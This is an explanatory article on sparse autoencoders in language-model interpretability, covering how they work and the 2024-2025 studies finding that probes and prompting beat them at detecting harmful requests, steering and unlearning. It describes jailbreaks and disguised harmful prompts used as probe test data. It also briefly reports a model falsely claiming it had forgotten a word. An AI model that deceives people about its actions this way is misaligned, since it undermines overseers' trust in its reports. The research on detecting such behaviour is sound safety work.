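# How proponents of sparse autoencoders answered the negative results of 2024 and 2025

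## What sparse autoencoders are and what was hoped of them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one. It takes the numbers that a language model computes at some point in its processing and rebuilds them from a handful of units, out of thousands or millions. Ideally each unit stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or an error in computer code, so that researchers can inspect what the model represents without guessing from its output. From 2023 SAEs became one of the main tools of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. Then several studies in 2024 and 2025 found that simpler methods did better on practical tasks, and researchers began to argue about what those results meant.

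### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, with perhaps 512 numbers in a small model. The activation marks a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

Much interpretability work rests on the idea that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic example from word vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" produces the vector for "queen". If this holds generally, an activation is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present.

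If each concept had its own neuron, each entry in the list would mean one thing. Some neurons in vision models do respond to a single concept, but neurons in language models seldom do. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they learn very little from seeing that it is active.

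Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as the explanation. A space of 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but many more that are almost at right angles. A network that uses the extra directions can represent more concepts than it has neurons, and each neuron then takes part in many concepts. The concepts interfere with one another, because a concept that is present also registers faintly along neighbouring directions. This interference stays small if each concept is rare, since neighbouring concepts then seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can filter out the faint signals. In one of the paper's toy networks, five artificial features had to fit into two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features when all five were present all the time, but it stored more than two, at angles to each other, when the features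 were rare.

So superposition occurs in toy networks, but in 2022 and 2023 it was still a hypothesis for real language models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results would generalise, and some researchers disputed the hypothesis in 2026.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model whose neurons were readable from the start, but gave up because training on next-token prediction rewards polysemantic neurons even where there is no superposition. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The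 remaining option was to look for directions in a model that had already been trained.

### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

Mathematicians know the search for such directions as dictionary learning, and an SAE is a cheap, approximate way of doing it. It has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes a value for every unit, or latent, from the activation $x$:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

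Here $w_i$ is a list of learned weights, $b_i$ is a learned constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second layer, the decoder, adds up the directions $d_i$ of the active latents, each scaled by its value:

$$\hat{x}=b_{\mathrm{dec}}+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The directions together make up the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise a loss, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write as:

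$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with latent activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the values tiny and the directions long. The procedure uses no labels.

An invented example with three dimensions and four latents shows the effect. The activation is (1.9, 2.4, 1.1), $\lambda$ is 0.1, the decoder's constant is zero, and each latent has the same weights in the encoder as in the decoder.

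| Latent | Direction | Constant | Before ReLU | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | −2.0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | −2.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | −0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.06 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Only latents 3 and 4 are active, so L0, the number of active latents per token, is 2 here. Researchers usually report L0 as an average. The decoder computes 1.0 × (0, 0, 1) + 3.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.8, 2.4, 1.0). The squared error is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.1 × 4.0, so the loss is 0.42. Latents 1, 2 and 3 could have rebuilt the activation perfectly with values of 1.9, 2.4 and 1.1, but the penalty would have been 0.54. Training therefore favours the reconstruction that uses two latents. If latent 3 stands for questions and latent 4 for San Francisco, the activation can be interpreted as a question about San Francisco, with a small remainder that the dictionary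 does not capture.

The values of 1.0 and 3.0 are slightly below the best fit, which would be 1.1 and 3.06. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe this shrinkage as a known side effect of L1 penalties in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the penalty, keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. With K = 2, it would keep the same two latents. BatchTopK fixes the total number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns the threshold above which a latent counts as active.

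A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it takes the input of some component of the model, such as one layer's block of neurons, and predicts that component's output through a few active latents. It therefore approximates a step of the computation, whereas an SAE describes the activations at one point in the model. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat SAEs and transcoders as one family, and the two are also grouped together in many of the arguments for and against SAEs.

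### Naming latents, and how a linear probe differs

Training produces thousands of latents that have numbers but no names. That is too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers have a language model do it, which is called automated interpretation. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, adapted a procedure from OpenAI. They ran 64-token text fragments through the model being studied and recorded where a latent was active. They then showed GPT-4 five of the fragments that activated the latent most and asked it to explain them. Using only that explanation, GPT-3.5 predicted how active the latent would be on ten other fragments, five highly activating and five random. The latent's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activations.

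The scores vary a lot. Among the first five latents of one dictionary, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, legal terms scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no description. On average, the latents scored well above random directions and older statistical decompositions in the early layers of the model, but had almost no advantage by the final layer. Scores also dropped when the test used only random fragments. A latent's name is a guess that has passed a moderately difficult test, and readers of published lists can easily mistake it for something more certain.

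To build a linear probe, a researcher first picks a concept, such as harmful requests, then collects activations from texts labelled as harmful or harmless and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The probe computes a score $w\cdot x+b$, just as an SAE's encoder does for each latent before the ReLU. But the probe learns its weights from labels for one chosen concept, while an SAE is trained to reconstruct all the activations using few active latents at a time.

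Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for harmful requests gives two harmful requests scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones scores of 0.6 and 0.1. It ranks the harmful request higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

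A probe's good AUC shows that the information is in the activation, but not that the model treats the concept as a unit. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023) gives the example of a vision model that detects dog heads. One layer before the dog-head detector, the model already has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and a probe can combine these into an accurate "dog detector" that the model has not yet formed. This distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants to find pictures of dogs.

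In an early comparison of SAE latents with probes, Templeton and colleagues built probe directions from the same one or few examples they had used to pick out the latents, subtracting the activations of the negative examples from those of the positive ones. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them most, and pushing the model's activations along them usually failed to change its behaviour as intended, even where the matching latent worked. This is a weak kind of probe, and they limited the finding to cases with very few examples and left open whether the advantage matters in practice. Their better argument was that one SAE training run yields millions of directions, and finding a relevant one afterwards may take a single prompt, while each new probe can need its own data set.

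### How expectations rose

In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues published results from small open models. Besides the interpretability scores, they reported a causal result on sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to ...". They could shift the model's answer from one name to another by editing latents, and they needed to edit fewer latents than components from a standard statistical decomposition.

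A month later Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, examined a model with a single layer of 512 neurons and split its activations into 4,096 latents. Their main example was a latent for Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron did anything similar. One team member also scored a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

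That was one very small model, and nobody knew whether the method would work on large ones. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. One latent fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers held that latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Other latents responded to deception, flattery, biological weapons and hidden flaws in code. In one test the team asked the model to forget a word, and it falsely replied that it had. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the reply. Raising that latent's activation made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget.

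People were understandably excited, but the paper was more careful. It warned that a latent for lying shows that a model has the concept of lying, not that it lies.

### Three hopes, and the safety case built on them

In March 2025 Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it was deprioritizing SAE research. Sam Marks of Anthropic copied a discussion of that decision to the Alignment Forum. In it, Nanda distinguished three hopes people had for SAEs: "finding unknown unknowns", representing them crisply, and ideally decomposing activations completely.

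Finding unknown unknowns means discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. For example, Bricken and colleagues found three latents that fired on base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. One fired more on letters and another more on digits. The team could not explain the third until they noticed that it fired on strings that decode to ordinary text. Nobody would have collected labels for such strings, so nobody would have trained a probe to detect them. In 2025 Nanda still thought this hope was promising, though he considered it a weaker claim on its own.

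A crisp latent is active whenever its concept is present, and only then. The early papers had tested whether latents fired only on their concepts better than whether they fired every time those concepts appeared. The Arabic latent rarely fired strongly on anything but Arabic, but it did not fire on some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-", where another latent fired instead. Templeton and colleagues reported trouble measuring such misses at scale.

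Even when expectations were highest, it was doubtful that SAEs captured everything in a model's activations. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. In a similar test by Bricken and colleagues, the reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, and a dictionary 32 times as wide preserved 94.5%. The SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in its activations. In the largest of their dictionaries, about 65% of the latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

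These hopes can fail separately, so each negative result has to be matched to the hope it tests. A dictionary may still suggest useful hypotheses about a model even if its latents mix concepts and it misses many others. Another dictionary may reconstruct the model's activations almost perfectly using latents that nobody can interpret.

The most ambitious plan was to use sparse autoencoders to list everything a model represents. Elhage and colleagues had argued in 2022 that a complete list would let researchers make claims about everything the model might do, including on untested inputs. Cunningham and colleagues call this enumerative safety and describe it as an ambitious dream, in which a full account of the model's computations guarantees the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception. Any model that understands the world will represent deception, so the guarantee cannot depend on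 deception being missing from the list. Elhage and colleagues instead suggested showing that no representation of deception takes part in certain computations. Such a claim fails if the list has gaps, or if the latent for deception does not activate in some of the cases it should cover. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, though he also said it was the direction his group was working towards.

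Not everyone who worked on SAEs shared this hope. Marks wrote in 2025 that he had not realised how many people, perhaps most, valued SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety, and he agreed that those people should change their views substantially. He had never expected an exhaustive account to be worth much more than a vague one. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already, and he was content to treat SAEs as "a tool that does fancy clustering" with some loose connection to the model's mechanisms.

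## The evidence that simple methods do better on practical tasks

Even a tool that does "fancy clustering", in Marks's phrase, should help with some downstream task. Interpretability researchers use this term for a task that a person can describe without mentioning interpretability, such as spotting harmful requests or making a model forget hazardous biology. Between October 2024 and March 2025, four research groups published comparisons of SAEs with baselines, the methods people already use for such tasks, and SAEs did worse in most of the comparisons.

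### Probes on 113 data sets

In the widest comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and looked for conditions under which SAEs would help to train a probe. The probe had to tell, for example, whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, whether one sentence followed from another, or whether a tweet expressed happiness. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, because Google DeepMind had already released a large collection of SAEs for it, called Gemma Scope.

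For each text, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token. They trained five baseline probes directly on this activation: logistic regression (the usual linear probe), logistic regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For the SAE probes, they ran the activation through the SAE's encoder, picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples, and fitted a logistic regression to those latents alone. They expected this to help when good training data were scarce, because a probe trained on thousands of raw numbers can easily fit chance patterns in a small sample, and using only 16 meaningful latents should reduce that risk.

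A researcher who tries many SAEs and reports whichever scores best on the test data will sometimes find one that beats the baselines by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to the usual methods. They called this the "quiver of arrows" test, with each method as an arrow. The practitioner first trains every baseline, scores each one on a separate batch of labelled examples (the validation data), and keeps the best. That method's AUC on the test data is the quiver's score. The practitioner then adds the SAE probes and chooses again in the same way. The difference between the two test scores is the gain from the SAE probes.

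An invented example with three methods shows how the difference can come out negative.

| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| SAE probe | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Without the SAE probe, the practitioner picks logistic regression and gets 0.89. Adding the SAE probe to the options lowers the result to 0.88, because the practitioner picks it for its validation score, which overstates its performance.

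With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the test selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. This was unsurprising, because an SAE loses some of the information in an activation and an ordinary probe works well when data is plentiful. The researchers had mainly hoped that SAE probes would help under harder conditions.

They cut the training data to as few as two examples. They also reduced one class to as little as 5% of the examples. The test now selected SAE probes on as many as 40 data sets, but the average gain was negligible at every setting. Next they flipped up to half of the training labels at random. The quiver test doesn't work in this case because the validation labels are wrong too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no average advantage.

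The last condition was covariate shift, in which the test texts differ in kind from the training texts. A probe trained on English sentences might be tested on another language, and one trained on historical figures might be tested on cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally performed better than the SAE probe on eight such data sets. That is a small sample, but a few meaningful latents had seemed most likely to help in this condition. The core results were similar on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and newer SAE designs brought no statistically significant improvement.

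### Harmful requests behind new jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more in-depth study of one task, using probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to ignore its safety training, and the team wanted a probe that would still work on jailbreaks it wasn't trained on. They counted a harmful request as harmful even if the jailbreak failed.

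The team also disguised harmless requests to look dangerous, for example by asking how many words a dangerous instruction contains. The 4,046 training examples included four jailbreaks and two of these disguises. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from different collections and included two new jailbreaks and two new disguises, one of which asked the model to repeat a text in capitals.

An ordinary linear probe, which the team called "dense" because it uses every number in the activation, had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 out of distribution. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes that combined about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on fresh examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. The team had predicted the opposite because it assumed that a dense probe would rely on superficial cues and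 that a few good latents would not.

The SAEs may have done poorly because they were trained on almost no chat data. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without the model's own replies. The team therefore trained new SAEs on real chat data and, separately, further trained the existing ones on it. Both approaches helped substantially, and by about the same amount. After the further training, the best single latent came close to the dense probe in some cases, but overall the gap closed by only about half. Adding the probe's own training examples to the SAE's data made no significant difference.

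Part of the loss came from the SAE's reconstruction, before the team chose any latents. A dense probe trained on the reconstruction scored 0.048 lower out of distribution than one trained on the original activation, or 0.039 lower with a chat-trained SAE. On test data that resembled the training data, the gap was under 0.003.

The SAEs could not meaningfully beat a baseline of 0.999, but Smith and colleagues would still have counted a close second as a good sign if the SAE probe worked in a different way. They acknowledged that the comparison slightly favoured the dense probe, because it too benefited from their use of SAE latents to find and remove flaws in the training data. They noted that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also found linear probes better than SAE probes, in its case for detecting deceptive behaviour.

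### The dispute over pooling

Anthropic had published a more favourable result in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Trenton Bricken and others found that detectors for misuse of biology worked slightly better with SAE latents than with raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues suggested that their own results differed because Anthropic had used a single data set, which might be one of the few on which SAEs win. In their study, SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of data sets.

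They also suspected the pooling, the way a classifier combines the tokens of a prompt. Their own probes read only the last token, while the Anthropic team had used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. A latent for viruses then counts even if viruses come up only in the first sentence. The team had also max-pooled the raw activations, taking the highest value of each number across the prompt.

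Taking the maximum across tokens for both latents and raw activations puts the baseline at a disadvantage. A latent's maximum is meaningful if the latent is. In raw activations, a concept usually lies along a direction that involves many numbers at once, and taking each number's maximum separately combines values from different tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on raw activations, and it worked poorly.

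They gave the baseline a better way to pool. Their attention-pooled probe learns two directions, $q$ and $v$, and computes

$$\text{score}=\sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t\cdot v),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The direction $v$ reads the concept at each token, as an ordinary probe would, and $q$ determines how much each token counts. On a random selection of 60 data sets, max-pooled SAE probes beat the last-token baseline 19.6% of the time. When the baselines could pool by attention, and both sides could choose between pooled and last-token versions, the rate fell to 8.7%.

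So more than half of the apparent success came from letting the SAE probe use the whole prompt while the baseline used one token. The remaining 8.7% is still better than 2.2%, but on 60 data sets it amounts to about five wins. In a forum post about the study, its two lead researchers, Subhash and Josh, who had wanted SAEs to win, wrote that they had repeatedly seen a promising SAE result lose its advantage once they worked harder on the baseline.

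Smith and colleagues found that max-pooling helped SAE probes only a little on harmful requests. They suspected that the model had already gathered the relevant information at the marker that ends the user's turn, which would leave little to collect from earlier tokens. Jack Gallifant and others reported in 2025 that SAE classifiers beat classifiers on last-token activations in several safety-related data sets. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues both examined pooling, so pooling alone cannot explain why they disagree. Explaining the disagreement would require an experiment that held the model, data, choice of latents and classifier constant.

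### Concept detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on classification, which only reads activations, and on steering, which changes them. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration had made steering the best-known use of SAEs. The tests covered two layers in each of two Gemma chat models, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. This choice of concepts should have favoured the SAEs, since each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

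For each concept, a language model wrote 72 training texts that contained it, and another 72 texts without it served as negative examples. The detection test was harder because it included texts that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to make it bring the concept into its answers. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three counts: whether the concept was present, whether the answer followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A zero on any count makes the overall score zero, even if the answer contains the concept.

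These are the averages over the four layers for some of the methods.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent matched by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
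| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA trains a small set of additional weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction from labelled examples and uses it for both detection and steering. Difference-in-means is even simpler and subtracts the average activation of the negative texts from that of the positive ones.

The detection score of 0.695 was poor mostly because of how the latents were chosen. When the researchers ignored the descriptions and used the training labels to choose the latent that best separated the examples, the score rose to 0.917, which closed about nine tenths of the gap to the best method. But a classifier that used only word counts, and nothing from inside the model, scored 0.914. The vocabulary of the artificial texts evidently gave many concepts away, so small differences among scores above 0.9 are not very informative.

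Using labels to choose the SAE latent did not improve steering. Prompting and fine-tuning steered far better than the SAE, as did ReFT-r1 among the methods that edit activations. Difference-in-means had a smaller lead, beating the SAE on about 59% of concepts, with ties counted as half. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, so a direction that detects a concept well is apparently often a bad one for steering.

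### Whether better-chosen latents rescue steering

Wu and colleagues thought that the SAEs performed poorly at least partly because of the latents' descriptions. These came from automated interpretation, which tends to describe latents in terms of particular words and miss broader ideas. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offered another explanation, that many latents respond to something in the input but have no useful effect on the output. One latent they studied is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if "primary" had just appeared. A latent that promotes "hair" worked much better, leading the model to continue "She saw" with a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

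To find useful latents, Arad and colleagues gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplified one latent. They then checked whether the words that the latent's decoder direction promotes had become likely to come next. The resulting output score requires no labelled data and only one run of the model per latent. High-scoring latents occur mainly in later layers and seldom respond to the words they promote.

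When steering used only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, SAEs scored 0.546 on AxBench at layer 20 of the larger Gemma model and 0.470 at layer 31. Wu and colleagues had reported SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140 at these layers. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580, and prompting about 1.07 at both.

The improvement is real, but less of it comes from the filter than it appears. Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 in their own runs without any filtering, so at layer 31 three quarters of the gain over the published figure came from something else in their set-up. The filter also changes the test. Each concept in AxBench belongs to one latent, so discarding a latent removes its concept from the average, while the published baselines were scored on the whole list. The higher average doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a discarded concept.

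Later work supports the idea that selection matters but differs on how to select latents. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, presented at a 2026 conference, finds that an SAE's interpretability is only weakly correlated with how well it steers (a rank correlation of about 0.3). It proposes choosing latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token, which improved steering by 52.52% over choosing them by output score across three models. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering. Latents with directions similar to a probe's steer about equally well, so adding several of them may help when a concept is spread across latents.

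In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published the most direct reply to AxBench, *Steering LLMs?*, which replaced the automatic descriptions with human labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of each post on which it was active and found the tag that this share predicted best. After removing rare tags and latents with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each. On several forums, the SAE then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Leaving out the output-score filter made only a modest difference, which suggests that Wu and colleagues were right to suspect the descriptions.

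This method needs labelled data, so it loses one of the main attractions of SAEs. It can also steer only towards concepts for which the dictionary has a good latent. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels and stayed ahead overall. Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well. They describe steering as "controlled damage", and some of their examples support this description. When they amplified a latent for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave that answer 1.5 out of 2.

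A less favourable comparison comes from CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, whose results Lamsiyah and colleagues report in their survey of October 2026. The score combines answering in the right language with relevance to the question. Steering Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.5 with a difference-in-means direction computed from raw activations and 42.3 with one computed from SAE latents. However, the two methods did not have the same layers available, and the best layer was 20 for raw activations and 25 for the SAE. As Lamsiyah and colleagues say, the result favours one complete procedure over another and does not isolate the SAE as the cause.

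AxBench therefore underestimated what SAEs can do in steering, perhaps by a factor of two or three on well-chosen concepts. But neither Arad and colleagues nor Jørgensen and Hansen made SAE steering work as well as prompting the model. Prompting is a demanding baseline because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

The earliest of the four studies was also the least one-sided. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models forget dangerous biology while keeping their other knowledge. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four answer choices. This left 172 questions for one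 of the models.

The first experiment used a single latent for natural selection and adaptation. Setting it to zero whenever it became active had no noticeable effect. Its normal maximum was about 11. Forcing it down to about −20 switched the model's answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats from right to wrong, but hardly changed the model's predictions on ordinary text.

They needed more latents to remove more than a few facts. They discarded latents that were often active on Wikipedia text, ranked the rest by how often they were active on hazardous biology text, and set the top 10, 20 or 50 to negative values. They compared this method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a model to change its activations on hazardous text while keeping them the same on ordinary text.

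The SAE method and RMU could remove a similar amount of knowledge. The SAE method did more damage to answers about unrelated subjects such as history and geography, though it seemed to disturb the prediction of ordinary web text less than RMU did. After RMU, one of the models answered "A" to 62% of questions, which suggests that RMU had partly broken its ability to take the test. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs or the ways of intervening with them would have to improve before they could match fine-tuning.

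They also tested whether the latents' directions mattered by letting the SAE decide when to intervene but using the direction of a random latent for the intervention. On the newer model, unlearning became much worse, as expected if the original directions remove the relevant knowledge. On the older model, random directions worked just as well, so the SAE may have served only to detect biology, with any large disturbance enough to spoil the answer.

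Other researchers continued to use SAEs for unlearning, and *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends the approach. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe later methods that first classify the input and intervene only when necessary, and others that use SAEs to guide changes to the model's weights. Changing the weights matters because suppressing latents leaves the knowledge in the model, and anyone with a copy can switch the intervention off. It is hard to tell whether the newer methods beat fine-tuning, because a fair comparison would have to use the same knowledge to remove, the same abilities to preserve and the same attempts to teach the knowledge back.

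### What DeepMind concluded

DeepMind deprioritised only fundamental research on SAEs, and only for the time being. Smith and colleagues found their own probing results disheartening but would not have changed direction because of them alone. They also cited negative results on probing, steering and unlearning from Kantamneni, Wu, Farrell and their colleagues. In his exchange with Marks, Nanda added that SAEs had turned out to have many defects, such as missing concepts and latents that often failed to respond, and that their few successes on practical tasks seemed niche and contrived.

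The clearest of those successes was a 2024 experiment by Adam Karvonen and others, in which switching off latents was the best way to stop a model from writing regular expressions, the compact patterns that programmers use to search text. Smith and colleagues thought this was an easy concept for an SAE to capture. Their main argument was that if SAEs were a big step forward for interpretability, it should not have been so hard to find tasks on which they beat the alternatives, even though any one failure might mean only that someone had picked an unsuitable task. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a "magic bullet" and guessed that the field had invested somewhat too much in them.

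Smith and colleagues wrote in the announcement that they did not think SAEs were useless or that nobody should work on them, and they planned to keep using them, particularly to explore puzzling behaviour in models. They declined to generalise from their jailbreak experiment to every case of out-of-distribution probing. They could not tell which defects of SAEs were fundamental and which were fixable, and they encouraged other researchers to study those defects and spend less effort on small improvements in the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They said they might return to SAEs if there was significant progress on the core problems. In the meantime they turned to comparing different versions of a model, and to studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering.

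## Whether a probing contest tests sparse autoencoders at all

Nanda thought his team's jailbreak experiment had tested two of the three hopes for SAEs: crisp latents and a complete decomposition. He argued that an SAE that came close to achieving both should have done better. Marks disagreed, saying that probing experiments of this kind test neither hope.

### The objection and the reply

Marks imagined a flawless SAE that splits activations completely into concepts people can understand. He thought a probe using a few of its latents might still not generalise much better than a dense probe. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, which could be false even if SAEs worked perfectly. He concluded that we learn little about SAEs in particular when SAE probes lose.

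He was still glad that someone had run the experiments, because the claim about classifiers might have been true, though he found the arguments for it somewhat weak. His objection applied only when the SAE does nothing but restrict the probe to a few latents. He considered it a fair test if a person chooses which latents to keep based on their understanding of them.

The possibility that a flawless SAE could lose isn't enough to support Marks's conclusion, because the strength of the evidence from a loss depends heavily on how likely a good SAE was to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flawless SAE would win the contest half the time and a bad one a tenth of the time. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely and then sees a loss should put the chance of a flawless SAE at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%. If a flawless SAE would win only a fifth of the time, the figure is 47%,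 barely below the 50% they started with.

Nanda replied that if people want to justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with an SAE probe that came a close second, but he thought the large gap implied that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck". He added that his team disagreed about how much weight to give this one experiment.

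The objection is partly right under the first of Nanda's two possibilities. If the model has no concept of harmful intent, an SAE that doesn't find one describes the model correctly. But that SAE still doesn't help someone who needs to detect harmful requests, so Nanda's practical point holds either way.

The objection also does not apply to one common use of probing, which is to compare SAEs with each other. SAEBench, a set of tests for such comparisons, includes a score for probes restricted to a few latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes this score as a measure of how well an SAE separates concepts into a small number of latents. Researchers can use it to rank SAEs without assuming that a good SAE would beat a dense probe.

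### Whether a flawless dictionary would win

The researchers who ran the contests came to share some of Marks's doubt. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that even the model's "true" representations might give a probe only a mild advantage. Smith and colleagues wrote that, in hindsight, they were much more confused about whether even an optimal SAE should beat linear probes out of distribution.

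Demian Till, commenting on the forum post by Subhash and Josh, gave three reasons an ideal SAE might lose. The study used one layer of the model for every task, and the model may represent some of the concepts cleanly only at other layers. It may not represent some concepts cleanly at any layer. Gemma-2-9B, for example, probably doesn't track whether the second half of a prompt follows logically from the first unless someone asks it to. Some tasks may also depend on many basic concepts at once, which puts a probe with 16 latents at a disadvantage. In all three cases, a dense probe can still do fairly well by adding up many weak clues.

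Someone who replied to Till agreed that the choice of layer might favour ordinary probes, but doubted that it made a big difference. They also accepted that the results matter little to anyone who wants SAEs only for discovering concepts. The results fit the idea that SAEs capture the model's own concepts and "not the things we want", which would still make SAEs much less useful in practice.

Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so nobody can run the contest there with a flawless dictionary, but researchers can run it with artificial activations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a linear probe can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

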